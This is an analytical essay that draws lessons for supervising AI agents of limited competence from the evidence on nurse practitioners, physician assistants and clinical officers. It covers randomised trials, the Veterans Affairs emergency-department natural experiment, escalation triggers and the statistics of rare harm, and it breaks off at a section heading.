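# Supervising AI agents of limited competence: lessons from nurse practitioners and physician assistants

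## Mid-level clinicians, their supervisors and AI agents

A mid-level clinician is a health worker who diagnoses and treats patients with less training than a physician. Examples include nurse practitioners (NPs) and physician assistants or associates (PAs) in the United States and increasingly elsewhere, and clinical officers in Kenya, Uganda, Malawi and several other African countries. Many people in these professions reject the label "mid-level", but researchers who compare the professions still use it.

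Health systems have had to decide what nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do on their own, when they must call a physician, and who checks their work. Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to make much the same decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions that it has some freedom to choose. Current agents handle some cases very well and others badly, and the person responsible for an agent cannot check every case. The clinical record on this problem is long, covers millions of patients and includes failures, so it is a natural place to look for lessons, though they may not transfer to AI agents.

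### The professions and their training

An NP is a nurse with graduate training. NPs diagnose, treat and manage acute and chronic disease, order and interpret tests, and prescribe medication, according to *nurse practitioners in primary care*, a page from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP). AANP's *Thousands of Nurse Practitioners Gather in Las Vegas* (2026) puts the number of licensed NPs in the United States above 461,000. According to *What is a PA?*, from the PAs' national association, AAPA, there are more than 200,000 PAs, who do much the same work and also assist in surgery. The two professions differ more in schooling than in daily practice. PAs study general medicine under a curriculum modelled on medical school's, while NPs train in advanced nursing and choose a type of patient to specialise in, such as children.

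An American physician spends four years at college, four in medical school and three to seven in residency, which is supervised hospital work after the degree. An NP needs a four-year nursing degree and then a master's, which takes one to two years, or a doctorate, which takes three to four. NPs are not required to do a residency. Chan and Chen (2022) estimate in *The Productivity of Professions* that physicians get about twice as much training as NPs. A PA programme takes about 27 months after a bachelor's degree.

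Time spent with patients during training also varies. PA students complete more than 2,000 hours of clinical rotations, according to AAPA. The current standard for NP students is 750 hours of direct patient care, but *Exploring NP Education* (Idzik, 2026) reports a survey of programmes in which the average requirement was in the high 600s, and around 600 for master's programmes. The hours are not strictly comparable, since NP students are already nurses and many PA students have worked as paramedics or medical assistants.

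A clinical officer in Kenya takes a three-year diploma and a year's internship, according to *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* (Couper, Ray and colleagues, 2018). A Kenyan doctor takes a six-year degree and a year's internship, according to *The influence of internship training experience*, a study of young doctors' careers. The length of a clinical officer's training varies by country. *Skilled Birth Attendants*, which compared nine African countries, found that it was three years in Tanzania and six in Zimbabwe, where candidates must already be nurses.

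All of these professions began with a shortage of doctors. Uganda created its clinical officers in 1918 and Kenya followed in 1928, mainly to serve rural areas (Cele and Sujee, 2026, *A critical pedagogy approach to reimagining professionalism in clinical associate/clinical officer training*). In the United States, the NP and PA professions both date from 1965. That year the nurse Loretta Ford and the physician Henry Silver started the first NP programme to bring primary care to people who lacked it (Peterson, 2017, *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care*), and Eugene Stead founded the PA programme at Duke University. *An Examination of the Opinions of NHS Stakeholders*, a British study of PAs, traces Stead's idea to a scarcity of clinicians as doctors specialised after the Second World War. The first trainees were military paramedics, many of them back from Vietnam, according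 to *New Role, New Country*.

The shortage matters for judging the results because the alternative to a mid-level clinician, for many of these patients, was a long wait or no care. A finding that care was worse than a physician's therefore doesn't show that it was worse than what the patient would otherwise have had. The shortage also means that supervisors can be scarce. *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems* (Ajayi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts 25,400 clinical officers and 12,792 registered doctors in Kenya in 2021. *Improving healthcare delivery at a district hospital through teaching interns* reports that the few doctors in Malawi's district hospitals spend much of their time on administration, and that clinical officers provide most of the care. Supervision that exists on paper may amount to very little in those hospitals.

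### One consultation

Suppose a 67-year-old woman comes to a primary care clinic with a fever and a cough. A PA sees the patients there, and a physician down the corridor has signed an agreement to supervise the PA, as most US states require. The clinic and its rules are fictional, but the arrangement is ordinary.

The woman arrives as an undifferentiated patient, meaning that nobody has yet diagnosed her problem or worked out how urgent it is. An assistant takes her temperature, pulse and blood oxygen. The PA asks about the cough, listens to her chest, orders an X-ray, sees pneumonia in one lung, prescribes an antibiotic and books a phone call for two days later. The PA has acted alone, and properly so, because chest infections in adults fall within the PA's scope of practice, the tasks and kinds of patient that the rules allow the PA to handle.

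A physician delegates to the PA both the task of treating certain patients and the authority to do it, but keeps some responsibility for how they fare. *National trends in the United States of America physician assistant workforce* states that a physician in the United States may delegate only duties that fall within both the physician's own scope of practice and the PA's training and experience. A dermatologist therefore cannot delegate heart surgery to a PA, even one who has assisted at many such operations.

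The clinic's protocol tells the PA to call the physician about any adult whose blood oxygen is below 92 percent. If the same woman's blood oxygen were 88 percent, the PA would have to call even if quite certain that she had a simple pneumonia. The low reading is a trigger, a stated condition that requires escalation (bringing the case to someone with more competence or authority) whether or not the clinician feels unsure. Triggers are crude, because a patient with long-standing lung disease may live at 90 percent and cause an unnecessary call at every visit, while someone who is getting worse quickly may still be at 94 percent and not cause a call.

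Or suppose her oxygen is normal but she mentions that she has been losing weight since the spring. Perhaps no rule covers this. Then the physician will hear of it only if the PA notices that the weight loss does not fit a three-day infection.

When a PA escalates a case, either the PA or the physician may make the decision. The physician may listen, agree and let the PA carry on. When a PA defers, they leave the decision to the physician. If the woman has a transplanted kidney and takes drugs that suppress her immune system, the clinic's rules may put any change to those drugs outside the PA's scope. The PA then gathers the facts and the physician decides. A PA can also defer when no rule requires it, if the case is beyond their competence.

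How much of this the physician sees depends on the kind of supervision. Under direct supervision, the physician takes part in the case or checks it before anyone acts, for instance by looking at the X-ray before the PA prescribes. Under indirect supervision, the physician is available by phone or reviews some of the week's records on Friday. That review may help later patients but will often come too late for the patients in those records, and the phone helps only if the PA decides to call. Indirect supervision therefore relies on the PA's judgement even though that judgement is in doubt, and triggers exist partly to reduce this reliance.

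A health system can also loosen supervision as a clinician gains experience. Ajayi and colleagues describe how South Africa does this for clinical associates, a newer profession similar to clinical officers. Associates work under supervision for five years before they may practise independently. A doctor must supervise the first two years, and after that an experienced fellow associate may take over for part of the time.

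Before the PA met the woman, somebody at the front desk had judged her well enough to see the PA. This kind of sorting affects the case mix, meaning the difficulty and severity of the cases a clinician receives, and it can make a simple comparison of clinicians misleading. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million emergency department visits in the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans. They used day-to-day variation in who was on duty to remove the effect of sorting, and found that physicians did better than NPs. The raw figures had favored the NPs, whose patients had fewer preventable hospital stays in the following 30 days (0.8 percent, against 1.4 percent for physicians' patients). But the NPs' patients were also younger and had fewer other illnesses (3.2 on average, against 3.7).

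### AI agents and limited competence

An AI agent in the PA's position would question the woman, choose the tests, read the results, and then either write the prescription or pass the case on. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), an opinion piece about managing such systems in companies, describes agents that pursue goals, call tools (other software that the agent can operate), trigger actions and hand work to other systems. When a chatbot only answers questions, someone can read the answer before acting on it, but an agent may act before anyone has checked its decision.

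Systems close to this exist in medicine. Microsoft researchers have built a diagnostic tool that decides what to ask a patient, orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as it goes. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 highly unusual cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The physician Andrew Parsons, in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), cites a study in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients.

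"Limited competence" therefore describes how well an agent performs a task, not whether it is better or worse than its supervisor. An agent has limited competence when its reliability varies from case to case and the supervisor only partly knows how. An agent that outperforms the physician on average still has limited competence if it fails on some cases the physician would have got right and nobody can predict which ones.

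There is decent evidence that reliability varies in this way. Parsons argues that models are strong at diagnosis, which is largely pattern matching, and that doctors remain better at deciding what to do next, which means choosing among several reasonable options. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer, letting each model request further information one item at a time. The models averaged 66.6 percent on diagnosis, 58.8 percent on treatment and 43.6 percent on weighing the possible diagnoses. Newer models did better overall, so these scores have probably risen since. Still, a supervisor who saw only the final diagnoses would have overestimated the reasoning behind them.

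AI agents may also be weakest where mistakes do the most harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which argues against letting language models make clinical decisions alone, revisits a comparison between an OpenAI model and attending physicians on emergency cases. The model did better on diagnosis overall, but not significantly better at including the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a clinician has to rule out. It also worked from text that clinicians had already tidied up, which is quite different from seeing a patient with a cough whom no one has yet assessed. The same paper reports that models are least robust on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms.

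The second half of the definition, the supervisor's imperfect knowledge, is also familiar in medicine. Chan and Chen found that productivity varied much more among NPs, and among physicians, than it differed on average between the two professions. If one picks an NP and a physician at random, the NP is the more productive in as many as 38 percent of pairs. Yet the emergency departments sorted cases by job title and, within each profession, hardly matched harder cases to better clinicians. They either did not know who the better clinicians were or could not use that knowledge. Training records are also of little help in judging competence. Idzik points out that no American data set links an NP student's clinical hours to certification results or patient outcomes, and that passing the exam does not show competence. In East Africa, some of the people Couper and colleagues interviewed thought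 that the training prepared clinical officers for only half of the problems they met at work, while most of the mid-level workers surveyed across the whole study considered their own training adequate.

A benchmark, a standard set of test cases on which developers score a model, is roughly equivalent to a certification exam. A supervisor can use it to rule out incompetent agents but can learn little from it about how an agent will handle a particular case. Ferrazzi and Smith conclude that an agent should have no permanent rank, because the same system might work as an expert on a large data set but need checking as closely as an intern in a new or ambiguous situation. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody can tell which situation the agent is in.

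Some features of clinical supervision that protect patients may not work with an AI agent in the clinician's place. An oxygen trigger requires no judgement, so it should work about as well for an agent as for a PA, provided that someone measures the oxygen. The PA's unease about the weight loss is harder to replace. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a model that had the knowledge to ask a question but no objective that led it to ask, and an agent that never asks about weight will have no weight loss to report to its supervisor.

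Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Randomised trials assign similar patients to nurses and physicians, so case mix doesn't distort the comparison, but small or short trials can miss rare disasters. Natural experiments use chance variation in staffing or changes in the law to study far more patients, but their results are reliable only if the variation was effectively random. Studies that vary how closely clinicians are supervised test the effect of supervision most directly. Inquiries and case reports can show how a failure happened but not how often such failures happen, and audits show whether people call when the protocol requires it. Mathematical models can be used to derive a good rule for deferring, but the rule depends on the model's assumptions. Experiments with AI measure the agents directly, but each covers particular AI models that are soon replaced.

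## Randomised trials of care by nurses and by physicians

Researchers have been assigning patients at random to nurses or physicians since the 1960s, and in most trials the two groups of patients have done about equally well. Comparisons of PAs with doctors are a separate literature. The latest review, *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026), examined 82 trials with 28,041 patients for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials ranged in size from 7 to 1,907 patients, and most lasted a year. Registered nurses, specialist nurses and nurse practitioners stood in for junior and senior doctors on wards and in outpatient clinics, in fields such as cardiology, cancer and dermatology.

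| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Nurses compared with physicians (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 19 | 8,239 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.87 to 1.21) | Moderate |
| Patient safety events | 31 | 14,437 | Risk ratio 0.92 (0.84 to 1.01) | Low |
| Quality of life | 22 | 5,246 | Standardised difference 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.23) | Moderate |
| Direct costs | 36 | 15,230 | Not pooled; lower in 17 trials, higher in 9 | Low |

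A risk ratio is the risk among the nurses' patients divided by the risk among the physicians' patients, so 1 means no difference. The ratio for deaths is very close to 1, but its interval runs from 13 percent fewer deaths with nurses to 21 percent more. The quality-of-life difference, 0.10 standard deviations, is tiny. "Moderate" certainty means a moderate chance that the true effect differs from the estimate by enough to affect a decision, and "low" certainty means a high chance of this. Where nurses cost more, it was because of referrals, prescriptions and longer consultations.

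Some of these nurses worked autonomously and others under a doctor's supervision. *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse*, a Cochrane plain-language summary, reports no difference in any outcome when the nurse's level of responsibility was taken into account. This is weak evidence that supervision didn't matter, because the trials randomly assigned patients to a nurse or a physician but did not randomly assign nurses to more or less supervision. The people who designed each trial decided how much freedom its nurses would have and probably allowed more where the work looked safe, so the autonomous nurses may have had easier patients. Dividing the trials by level of responsibility also leaves fewer deaths and safety events in each group, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

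Butler points out in Cochrane's *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care* that some of the nurses' patients had earlier, more frequent or on-demand appointments, or extra education about their condition, and that this may have helped. A trial like that compares two ways of running a clinic, which differ in more than the clinicians' skill.

### Primary care and the Columbia trial

The corresponding review for primary care, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), is older. It covers 18 trials, all but one of them in high-income countries. Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients in total, counted deaths. About 4.8 patients per 1,000 died under nurses' care and 6.3 under doctors' care, a risk ratio of 0.77 (0.57 to 1.03). Laurant and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as low, partly because the trials were so varied.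 The estimate is also not very stable. It fell to 0.56 (0.33 to 0.95) when they left out one trial, in which nurses advised patients by phone. These results are better read cautiously, as showing no sign of extra deaths under nurses, since it is hard to believe that replacing doctors with nurses nearly halves deaths.

The nurses' patients also had slightly lower blood pressure than the physicians' patients (by 3.7 mmHg systolic) and were slightly more satisfied. The two groups received about as many prescriptions and went to emergency departments about as often. But the nurses' consultations were 39 percent longer on average, and their patients attended 19 percent more return visits. The extra time may explain some of the nurses' success, so a clinic that gave nurses only as much time with patients as physicians get might not see the same results.

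Mary Mundinger and colleagues at Columbia University avoided at least part of this problem in a trial published in JAMA in January 2000. They held nurse practitioners and physicians to the same productivity requirements, according to Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors. The patients, mostly Hispanic, had come to the emergency room or urgent care centre at Columbia Presbyterian Medical Center in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to primary care physicians or to an independent practice of nurse practitioners, who could prescribe drugs and had hospital privileges.

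Reviews give different patient numbers for this trial. Martínez-González, Djalali and colleagues (2014), in *Substitution of physicians by nurses in primary care*, list 1,181 in the nurses' group and 800 in the physicians' group. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care* lists 806 and 510, which add up to the 1,316 patients in press reports of the results. The most likely explanation is that the larger figures include everyone the researchers assigned and the smaller ones only those who entered the comparison. If so, about a third of each group dropped out before the comparison (32 percent of the nurses' patients and 36 percent of the physicians'). The trial included only seven NPs.

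After six months the researchers found no significant difference in the patients' health. Patients with diabetes or asthma did about equally well with either profession, and patients with high blood pressure had a somewhat lower diastolic reading under the NPs. The NPs kept fuller records of routine diabetes care. According to Laurant and colleagues, the NPs documented some patient education for 85 percent of their diabetic patients, compared with 42 percent for the physicians, and a long-term blood sugar test for 81 percent, compared with 66 percent.

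In the smaller subgroups, a sizeable difference may exist even where the trial found "no significant difference". Among patients with asthma, average peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) was 293 with the NPs and 320 with the physicians. That gap of about 8 percent could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real, and the trial was too small to determine which.

The internist Harold Sox wrote in the same issue of JAMA that evidence for treating the two professions as interchangeable was "far from convincing", according to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000). The American Medical Association complained that the trial's population was narrow. California Healthline's *JAMA*, a news item about the trial, describes the patients as mostly healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women. Their average age was about 44. Of the 18 trials that Laurant and colleagues reviewed,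 they judged only this one to be at high risk of bias on more than one criterion, because too many patients dropped out and because patients or staff may have crossed between the groups.

These are fair criticisms, though none suggests that the NPs did badly. The trial is reasonable evidence that NPs can manage common chronic diseases in middle-aged patients for six months, but much weaker evidence about older and sicker patients. Because the patients had already been through an emergency room or urgent care centre, the trial also provides little evidence about how the NPs would have handled the problems that first brought these patients in.

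### Protocols, backup and selected patients

The PA in the fictional clinic described earlier worked from a protocol, with a physician down the corridor. Most nurses in the primary care trials had similar support. In 18 of the 24 trials that Martínez-González and colleagues reviewed, the nurses followed guidelines or a protocol, and the reports of the other six mention none. Two narrower reviews by the same Zurich group found much the same. *Effects of Physician-Nurse Substitution on Clinical Parameters* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2014) counted protocols or guidelines in 9 of 11 trials, and *The impact of physician–nurse task shifting in primary care* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2015) in 10 of 12. Many trials appear in more than one of these reviews, so the counts should not be added together.

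A protocol can supply some of what a physician gets from training, and it is especially good at getting routine tasks done on time. In a Dutch diabetes trial that Laurant and colleagues describe, nurses stepped up treatment for 83 percent of patients with high blood sugar, compared with 50 percent for GPs. Nurses referred 71 percent of patients overdue for an eye check, and GPs referred 37 percent. The nurses seem to have followed the rules for diabetes better than the GPs did. That skill is valuable, but it is different from noticing that a patient's tiredness has nothing to do with her diabetes.

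The nurses in these trials also rarely had full autonomy. Martínez-González and colleagues could establish how much autonomy the nurses had in 22 of the 24 trials they reviewed. In 19 of these, the nurses made many decisions alone but still needed a physician for some things, such as signing a prescription, discussing a patient's records or drawing up a plan. The reviewers put the Columbia trial in this group, although its NPs had prescribing authority and hospital privileges. Nurses had full clinical autonomy in only three trials, which included 740 of the review's 38,974 patients, and only 306 of the 740 were in the nurses' groups.

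Nurses with full autonomy still had contact with GPs. For the Dutch diabetes trial, one of these three trials, Laurant and colleagues record a median of 1.4 consultations with a GP for each nurse's patient. The median length was one minute, which sounds like a nurse asking a quick question.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs commissioned a review of this narrower question, whether nurses working autonomously get the same results as physicians. McCleery, Christensen and colleagues (2014), in *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, found no differences in health status, quality of life, deaths or hospital stays, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to rule such differences out. They also criticised advocates of independent practice for often citing trials in which nurses did not work autonomously. In one such trial, the nurses had finished their master's programme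 two months earlier and could not prescribe independently, and a physician was always available to advise them and approve prescriptions and referrals.

Backup from doctors affects what a trial of nurse-led care measures, because researchers credit each outcome to the patient's group. Suppose a nurse is uneasy about a patient's breathlessness and calls the doctor, who finds a clot in the lung. If the patient survives, the researchers record a good outcome for nurse-led care. In a Spanish trial that Laurant and colleagues describe, nurses completed 86 percent of consultations without referring the patient to a GP, not counting referrals that the protocol required. GPs were therefore involved in at least 14 percent of consultations. Their involvement presumably helped the patients, but it means that the result reflects the work of both nurses and doctors. Some of those consultations might have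 gone worse if the nurses had had no one to call, and the trial cannot show how many.

Trial designers also limited which patients the nurses saw. Fourteen of the 24 trials in the largest Zurich review studied continuing care for complex conditions such as asthma, HIV or heart failure, usually after diagnosis. The rest included first visits or urgent care, often for minor illnesses. Laurant and colleagues excluded hospital emergency departments because they considered patients there not comparable with those in primary care.

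In one trial that comes closer to the hard case, NPs with full autonomy at a Veterans Affairs clinic in the 1990s treated undifferentiated patients whose average age was about 61. They ordered more than twice as many CT and MRI scans per patient as the qualified doctors did (0.32 against 0.13). Their patients also had more hospital admissions (0.43 per patient against 0.33), although this difference could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence because it was small, with 150 patients in the NPs' group, and did not assign patients properly at random. Still, its results look less like parity than those of the diabetes clinic trials. Perhaps the NPs used scans to settle uncertainty that they could not resolve in other ways.

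### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a trial follows 300 patients under a nurse's care and none of them comes to serious harm. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, the probability that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest rate of harm that a clean record cannot rule out is the one for which

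(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 patients it gives 3/300, or 1 percent. If the true rate of harm were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none in 300 patients would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Seeing no harm in 300 patients is therefore just about compatible with one serious miss in every hundred.

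Fully autonomous nurses treated 306 patients in the trials covered by the largest Zurich review. Even if none of these patients had suffered serious harm, the trials could not have ruled out a serious harm rate of about 1 percent.

Comparing two groups is harder still. Suppose that physicians miss a dangerous diagnosis in 1 patient per 1,000 and nurses miss it in 2 per 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, or 47,000 in all, far more than the 82 hospital trials enrolled between them. The largest of those trials had 1,907 patients, so we would expect about one miss among the physicians' patients and two among the nurses', too few to support a conclusion. Chan and Chen, whose emergency department study was far larger, also criticise the trials for being small.

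Counting all safety events together gives larger numbers but can hide the serious ones. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a minor event, such as a rash from a drug, whoever treats them. Suppose a further 0.1 percent have a catastrophic event under physicians and 0.3 percent under nurses. Catastrophes are then three times as common with nurses, yet the risk ratio for all events is 10.3/10.1, or 1.02, a difference no one would notice. Butler and colleagues' ratio of 0.92 for safety events is reassuring about common events, but it puts hardly any limit on how much more common rare ones could be with nurses.

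The number of clinicians in a trial matters as well as the number of patients. The Dutch diabetes trial had two nurses. If nurses vary as much as Chan and Chen found that NPs do, a good result from two nurses is mostly evidence about those two, however many patients they see.

### Whether pooling the trials answers the objection

Defenders of nurse-led care can reply that their argument does not depend on any single trial. The trials that Butler and colleagues reviewed took place in 20 countries and covered about a dozen specialties. In both Cochrane reviews, the results for deaths varied no more between trials than chance would produce. If nurses often missed fatal conditions, one would expect at least some of the trials to show more deaths under nurse-led care.

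This is a good reply when it comes to deaths. In primary care, the upper end of Laurant and colleagues' interval is a risk ratio of 1.03. At a death rate of 6.3 per 1,000, that is at most about 0.2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, a much tighter limit than a small trial could provide. The argument from rare harm also applies to physicians, who may be making rare, serious mistakes that nurses avoid and that trials of this size would miss.

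But pooling trials reduces only chance error. Most of the primary care trials had a protocol, selected patients and a physician within reach, so adding more trials of the same kind makes the estimate for that arrangement more precise but does not show what would happen without the physician. Pooling does not remove bias either. Martínez-González and colleagues found 11 percent fewer deaths with nurses overall, but 27 percent fewer in the trials that did not properly conceal which group the next patient would join. The advantage was smaller in trials with proper concealment, so at least part of it is probably an artefact of how researchers ran the weaker trials.

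The main disagreement is about patients whom the trials mostly left out. Physicians' groups argue that doctors are better with complicated diagnoses, unstable patients and people with several chronic diseases. McCleery and colleagues call this plausible, given how different the training is, but found that no one had tested it. They doubt that more randomised trials are the way to test it, and suggest that the Veterans Affairs system's routine records of performance and errors may be more informative.

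If an AI agent matched physicians in a trial of this kind, the result would justify similarly limited trust. Suppose a health system tests an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs under a written protocol, with a physician on call, and the patients do as well as usual. The health system has good reason to use the agent for that work under the same conditions, but the trial provides very little evidence of how the agent would do without the physician, or with patients who have not yet been diagnosed. If the trial followed 300 patients and none suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an agent treating 100,000 patients a year would seriously harm 1,000 of them.

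## Natural experiments on practice without supervision

McCleery and colleagues had suggested using the Veterans Affairs system's routine records. Those records became more useful in December 2016, when the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) gave its NPs full practice authority, which let them treat patients without a physician's supervision regardless of state law. Chan and Chen's emergency department study uses the records from January 2017 to January 2020. The study, since published in the *American Economic Review*, is probably the strongest evidence on unsupervised NPs treating undifferentiated patients.

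The December 2025 revision covers 1,118,836 daytime visits to 44 emergency departments, where 156 NPs and 1,348 physicians worked. The departments had to keep at least one physician on duty at all times. An unsupervised NP therefore had a physician nearby but could treat patients without involving them.

### The duty roster as an instrument

A natural experiment needs something that sends patients to one profession or the other for reasons unrelated to their health. Economists call this an instrument. Chan and Chen used the number of NPs on duty each day. Departments set their rosters months ahead, before anyone can know who will fall ill on a given day. No NP was on duty on 38 percent of the days in the data, one on 47 percent, and two or more on the rest.

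Rosters are not entirely random. NPs were on duty on 77 percent of weekdays but only 24 percent of weekend days, and patients who come in on a Sunday may differ from those who come in on a Monday. The study therefore compares visits within the same department, adjusting for year, month, day of the week and hour. Those factors explain about 70 percent of the variation in NP staffing, and the estimates rely on the remaining variation.

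The calculation is simple at heart. One more NP on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing an NP by 18.6 percentage points, so among 1,000 arrivals the extra NP moves about 186 people from physicians to NPs. Among all the arrivals, including those who still saw a physician, the rate of preventable hospital stays over the next 30 days rose by 0.047 percentage points, or about half a stay per 1,000 patients. (A preventable stay is one for a condition, such as asthma or diabetes, that good outpatient care can usually keep from getting that bad.) If the extra NP made a difference only to the 186 people who switched, the whole increase belongs to them:

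effect of seeing an NP = 0.047 / 0.186 ≈ 0.25 percentage points.

The average rate was 1.23 percent, so this is a rise of about 20 percent. The method compares everyone who came on one day with everyone who came on another, so it doesn't matter which patients the front desk chose for the NP.

This works only if similar patients arrive however many NPs are on duty, which seems to have been the case. With each extra NP on duty, patients' average age changed by 0.03 years and their average number of other illnesses by 0.006, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Chan and Chen also sorted patient information into eight groups, such as vital signs and diagnosis, and the estimates barely changed when they repeated the analysis with all 256 combinations of those groups.

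The method also assumes that an extra NP affects patients only by treating them, which is easier to doubt. Each extra NP on duty came with only 0.34 fewer physicians, so days with more NPs had more clinicians in total. Chan and Chen reply that an NP gets through less work than a physician, so capacity may have been about the same, and that spare staff should have improved patients' outcomes rather than worsened them. This reply is good for hospital stays but weaker for cost and length of stay, because emergency physicians who are less rushed keep patients longer and do more for them. However, the results changed only modestly when Chan and Chen counted each NP as anything from a quarter of a physician to a whole one.

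The estimates apply to patients who might have seen either an NP or a physician, depending on who was on duty. These patients had 3.3 other illnesses on average, compared with about 4.0 for those whom physicians would have treated anyway. The study therefore provides little evidence about how NPs would do with the sickest patients.

### Results and raw comparisons

The table shows the roster estimates beside an ordinary comparison of the NPs' and physicians' patients, which adjusts for age, other illnesses, vital signs, diagnosis and previous use of health care. "Points" are percentage points.

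| Outcome | Ordinary comparison: NPs' patients | Roster estimate: effect of seeing an NP (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 17% shorter | 11% longer (2% to 20% longer) |
| Cost of the visit | 10% lower | 7% higher (1% to 13% higher) |
| Admission to hospital | 3.0 points lower | 0.1 points higher (1.0 lower to 1.2 higher) |
| Preventable stay within 30 days | 0.07 points lower | 0.25 points higher (0.02 to 0.49 higher) |
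| Death within 30 days | 0.21 points lower | 0.12 points lower (0.34 lower to 0.11 higher) |

An average visit with an NP took 18 minutes longer and cost $66 more. The result for preventable stays matters more for patients, but its interval only just excludes zero. The result for deaths is inconclusive. About 1.25 percent of patients died within 30 days, so the interval ranges from about 27 percent fewer deaths with NPs to about 9 percent more. Chan and Chen wrote in the abstract of the 2022 version, *Physicians or Nurse Practitioners*, that NPs "achieve worse patient outcomes". The revised abstract mentions only the preventable stays, which is fairer because only one of the study's two measures of patients' health was worse with NPs.

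The ordinary comparison has the wrong sign for three of the five outcomes because the departments gave NPs easier patients. Adjusting for differences between patients helped surprisingly little. Before any adjustment, NPs appeared to cost 30 percent less per visit than physicians. Adjusting for the full set of medical facts reduced this advantage to 10 percent, but the roster estimate is that NPs cost 7 percent more. Whoever assigned the patients must have noticed things that were not recorded, such as how ill someone looked.

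Anyone who deploys an AI agent is likely to run into the same problem. An insurer might send straightforward claims to an agent and difficult ones to its staff, then find that the agent makes fewer errors. That comparison is nearly useless because the agent handled easier claims. Adjusting for the size and type of claim helps somewhat, but the VHA had far richer data than most companies, and its adjusted figures still showed a difference in the wrong direction. A better approach is to take the claims that the insurer thinks suitable for the agent and send a random share of them to staff. Accidental variation, such as an outage that takes the agent offline for a day, could also serve as an instrument, provided that a surge of difficult claims didn't cause the outage.

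### Asking for help

NPs asked for more help than physicians did. They requested a formal consult 2.6 percentage points more often (the average for all visits was 22.6 percent) and an X-ray 2.0 points more often (the average was 29.1 percent). They also ordered CT scans 1.2 points more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

Their prescriptions are consistent with this. A clinician who is less sure of a diagnosis has reason to lean towards the less harmful mistake. Leaving a serious infection untreated is usually worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic, so an unsure clinician should prescribe more antibiotics, but fewer opioids, because they can cause addiction. The share of patients with common infections who were prescribed antibiotics was 4.0 percentage points higher for NPs, although this estimate too is imprecise, and the share of all patients prescribed opioids was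 1.8 points lower. Even so, more of the NPs' patients came back with an infection. It seems that some patients got antibiotics they didn't need while others who needed them went without.

Chan and Chen suggest that the consults may be reassuring, because NPs sought advice even when no rule required it. The NPs did behave as if they knew they were less certain than physicians, which is the least one would want from anyone working unsupervised. But the extra advice did not close the gap in preventable stays. The NPs may have asked about the wrong patients, or the advice may have helped and the gap would otherwise have been larger, but the study can't show which.

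Experience narrowed the gap between NPs and physicians in speed more than in patient outcomes. The gap in length of stay was about half as large when each had seen roughly 108 more patients with the same diagnosis, but the gap in preventable stays did not shrink.

The consults mostly went to specialists outside the emergency department, so they do not show whether NPs also got informal help from the physicians working beside them. Chan and Chen rated each physician by whether fewer of that physician's patients died than predicted, using only days with no NP on duty. If NPs had been getting informal help, they should have done better on days when the physicians beside them were better, but they did not. The physicians did not seem to suffer from interruptions either. Patients who arrived between 5 and 8 in the morning, before NPs usually start work, did about as well under physicians on days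 when NPs came in later as on days when they didn't.

One interpretation is that a good physician in the department does little for an NP's patients if nobody has to review the case and no set condition requires the NP to call. But findings of no relationship deserve some caution because the ratings must be noisy. The average physician in the study treated about 630 patients, of whom about nine would have died within 30 days, too few for a precise rating. Such noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

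### Simple cases

Some of the evidence supports giving less trained clinicians the simple cases. Chan and Chen divided patients into four groups by how many other illnesses they had. NPs raised the cost of a visit by about 3 percent in the simplest group, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 12 percent in the most complex group. The gap in length of stay grew from about 4 percent to 28 percent.

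Preventable hospital stays showed the opposite pattern. Seeing an NP raised them by 0.56 percentage points in the simplest group, 0.44 in the next and 0.25 in the third, and lowered them by 0.51 in the most complex group. The last two differences could be due to chance. Among the roughly 5 percent of patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, the hospital admission rate was 26 percentage points higher with NPs than with physicians, and the rate of preventable stays afterwards was 3 points lower.

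Chan and Chen's explanation is that NPs put much more effort into complicated patients, and that this effort helped those patients. A patient with heart failure and kidney disease is obviously risky, so the NP orders tests, keeps the patient longer and admits more readily. The NP does none of this for a patient with no other illnesses. If that is right, the harm fell on patients who looked well but weren't.

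These subgroup estimates are imprecise, and some of the pattern might disappear in another health system. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that an agent is safe on easy cases. Someone has to judge that a case is easy, usually from a few facts available at the start, and the agent may do the most harm when that judgment is wrong.

### The nursing organisations' objections

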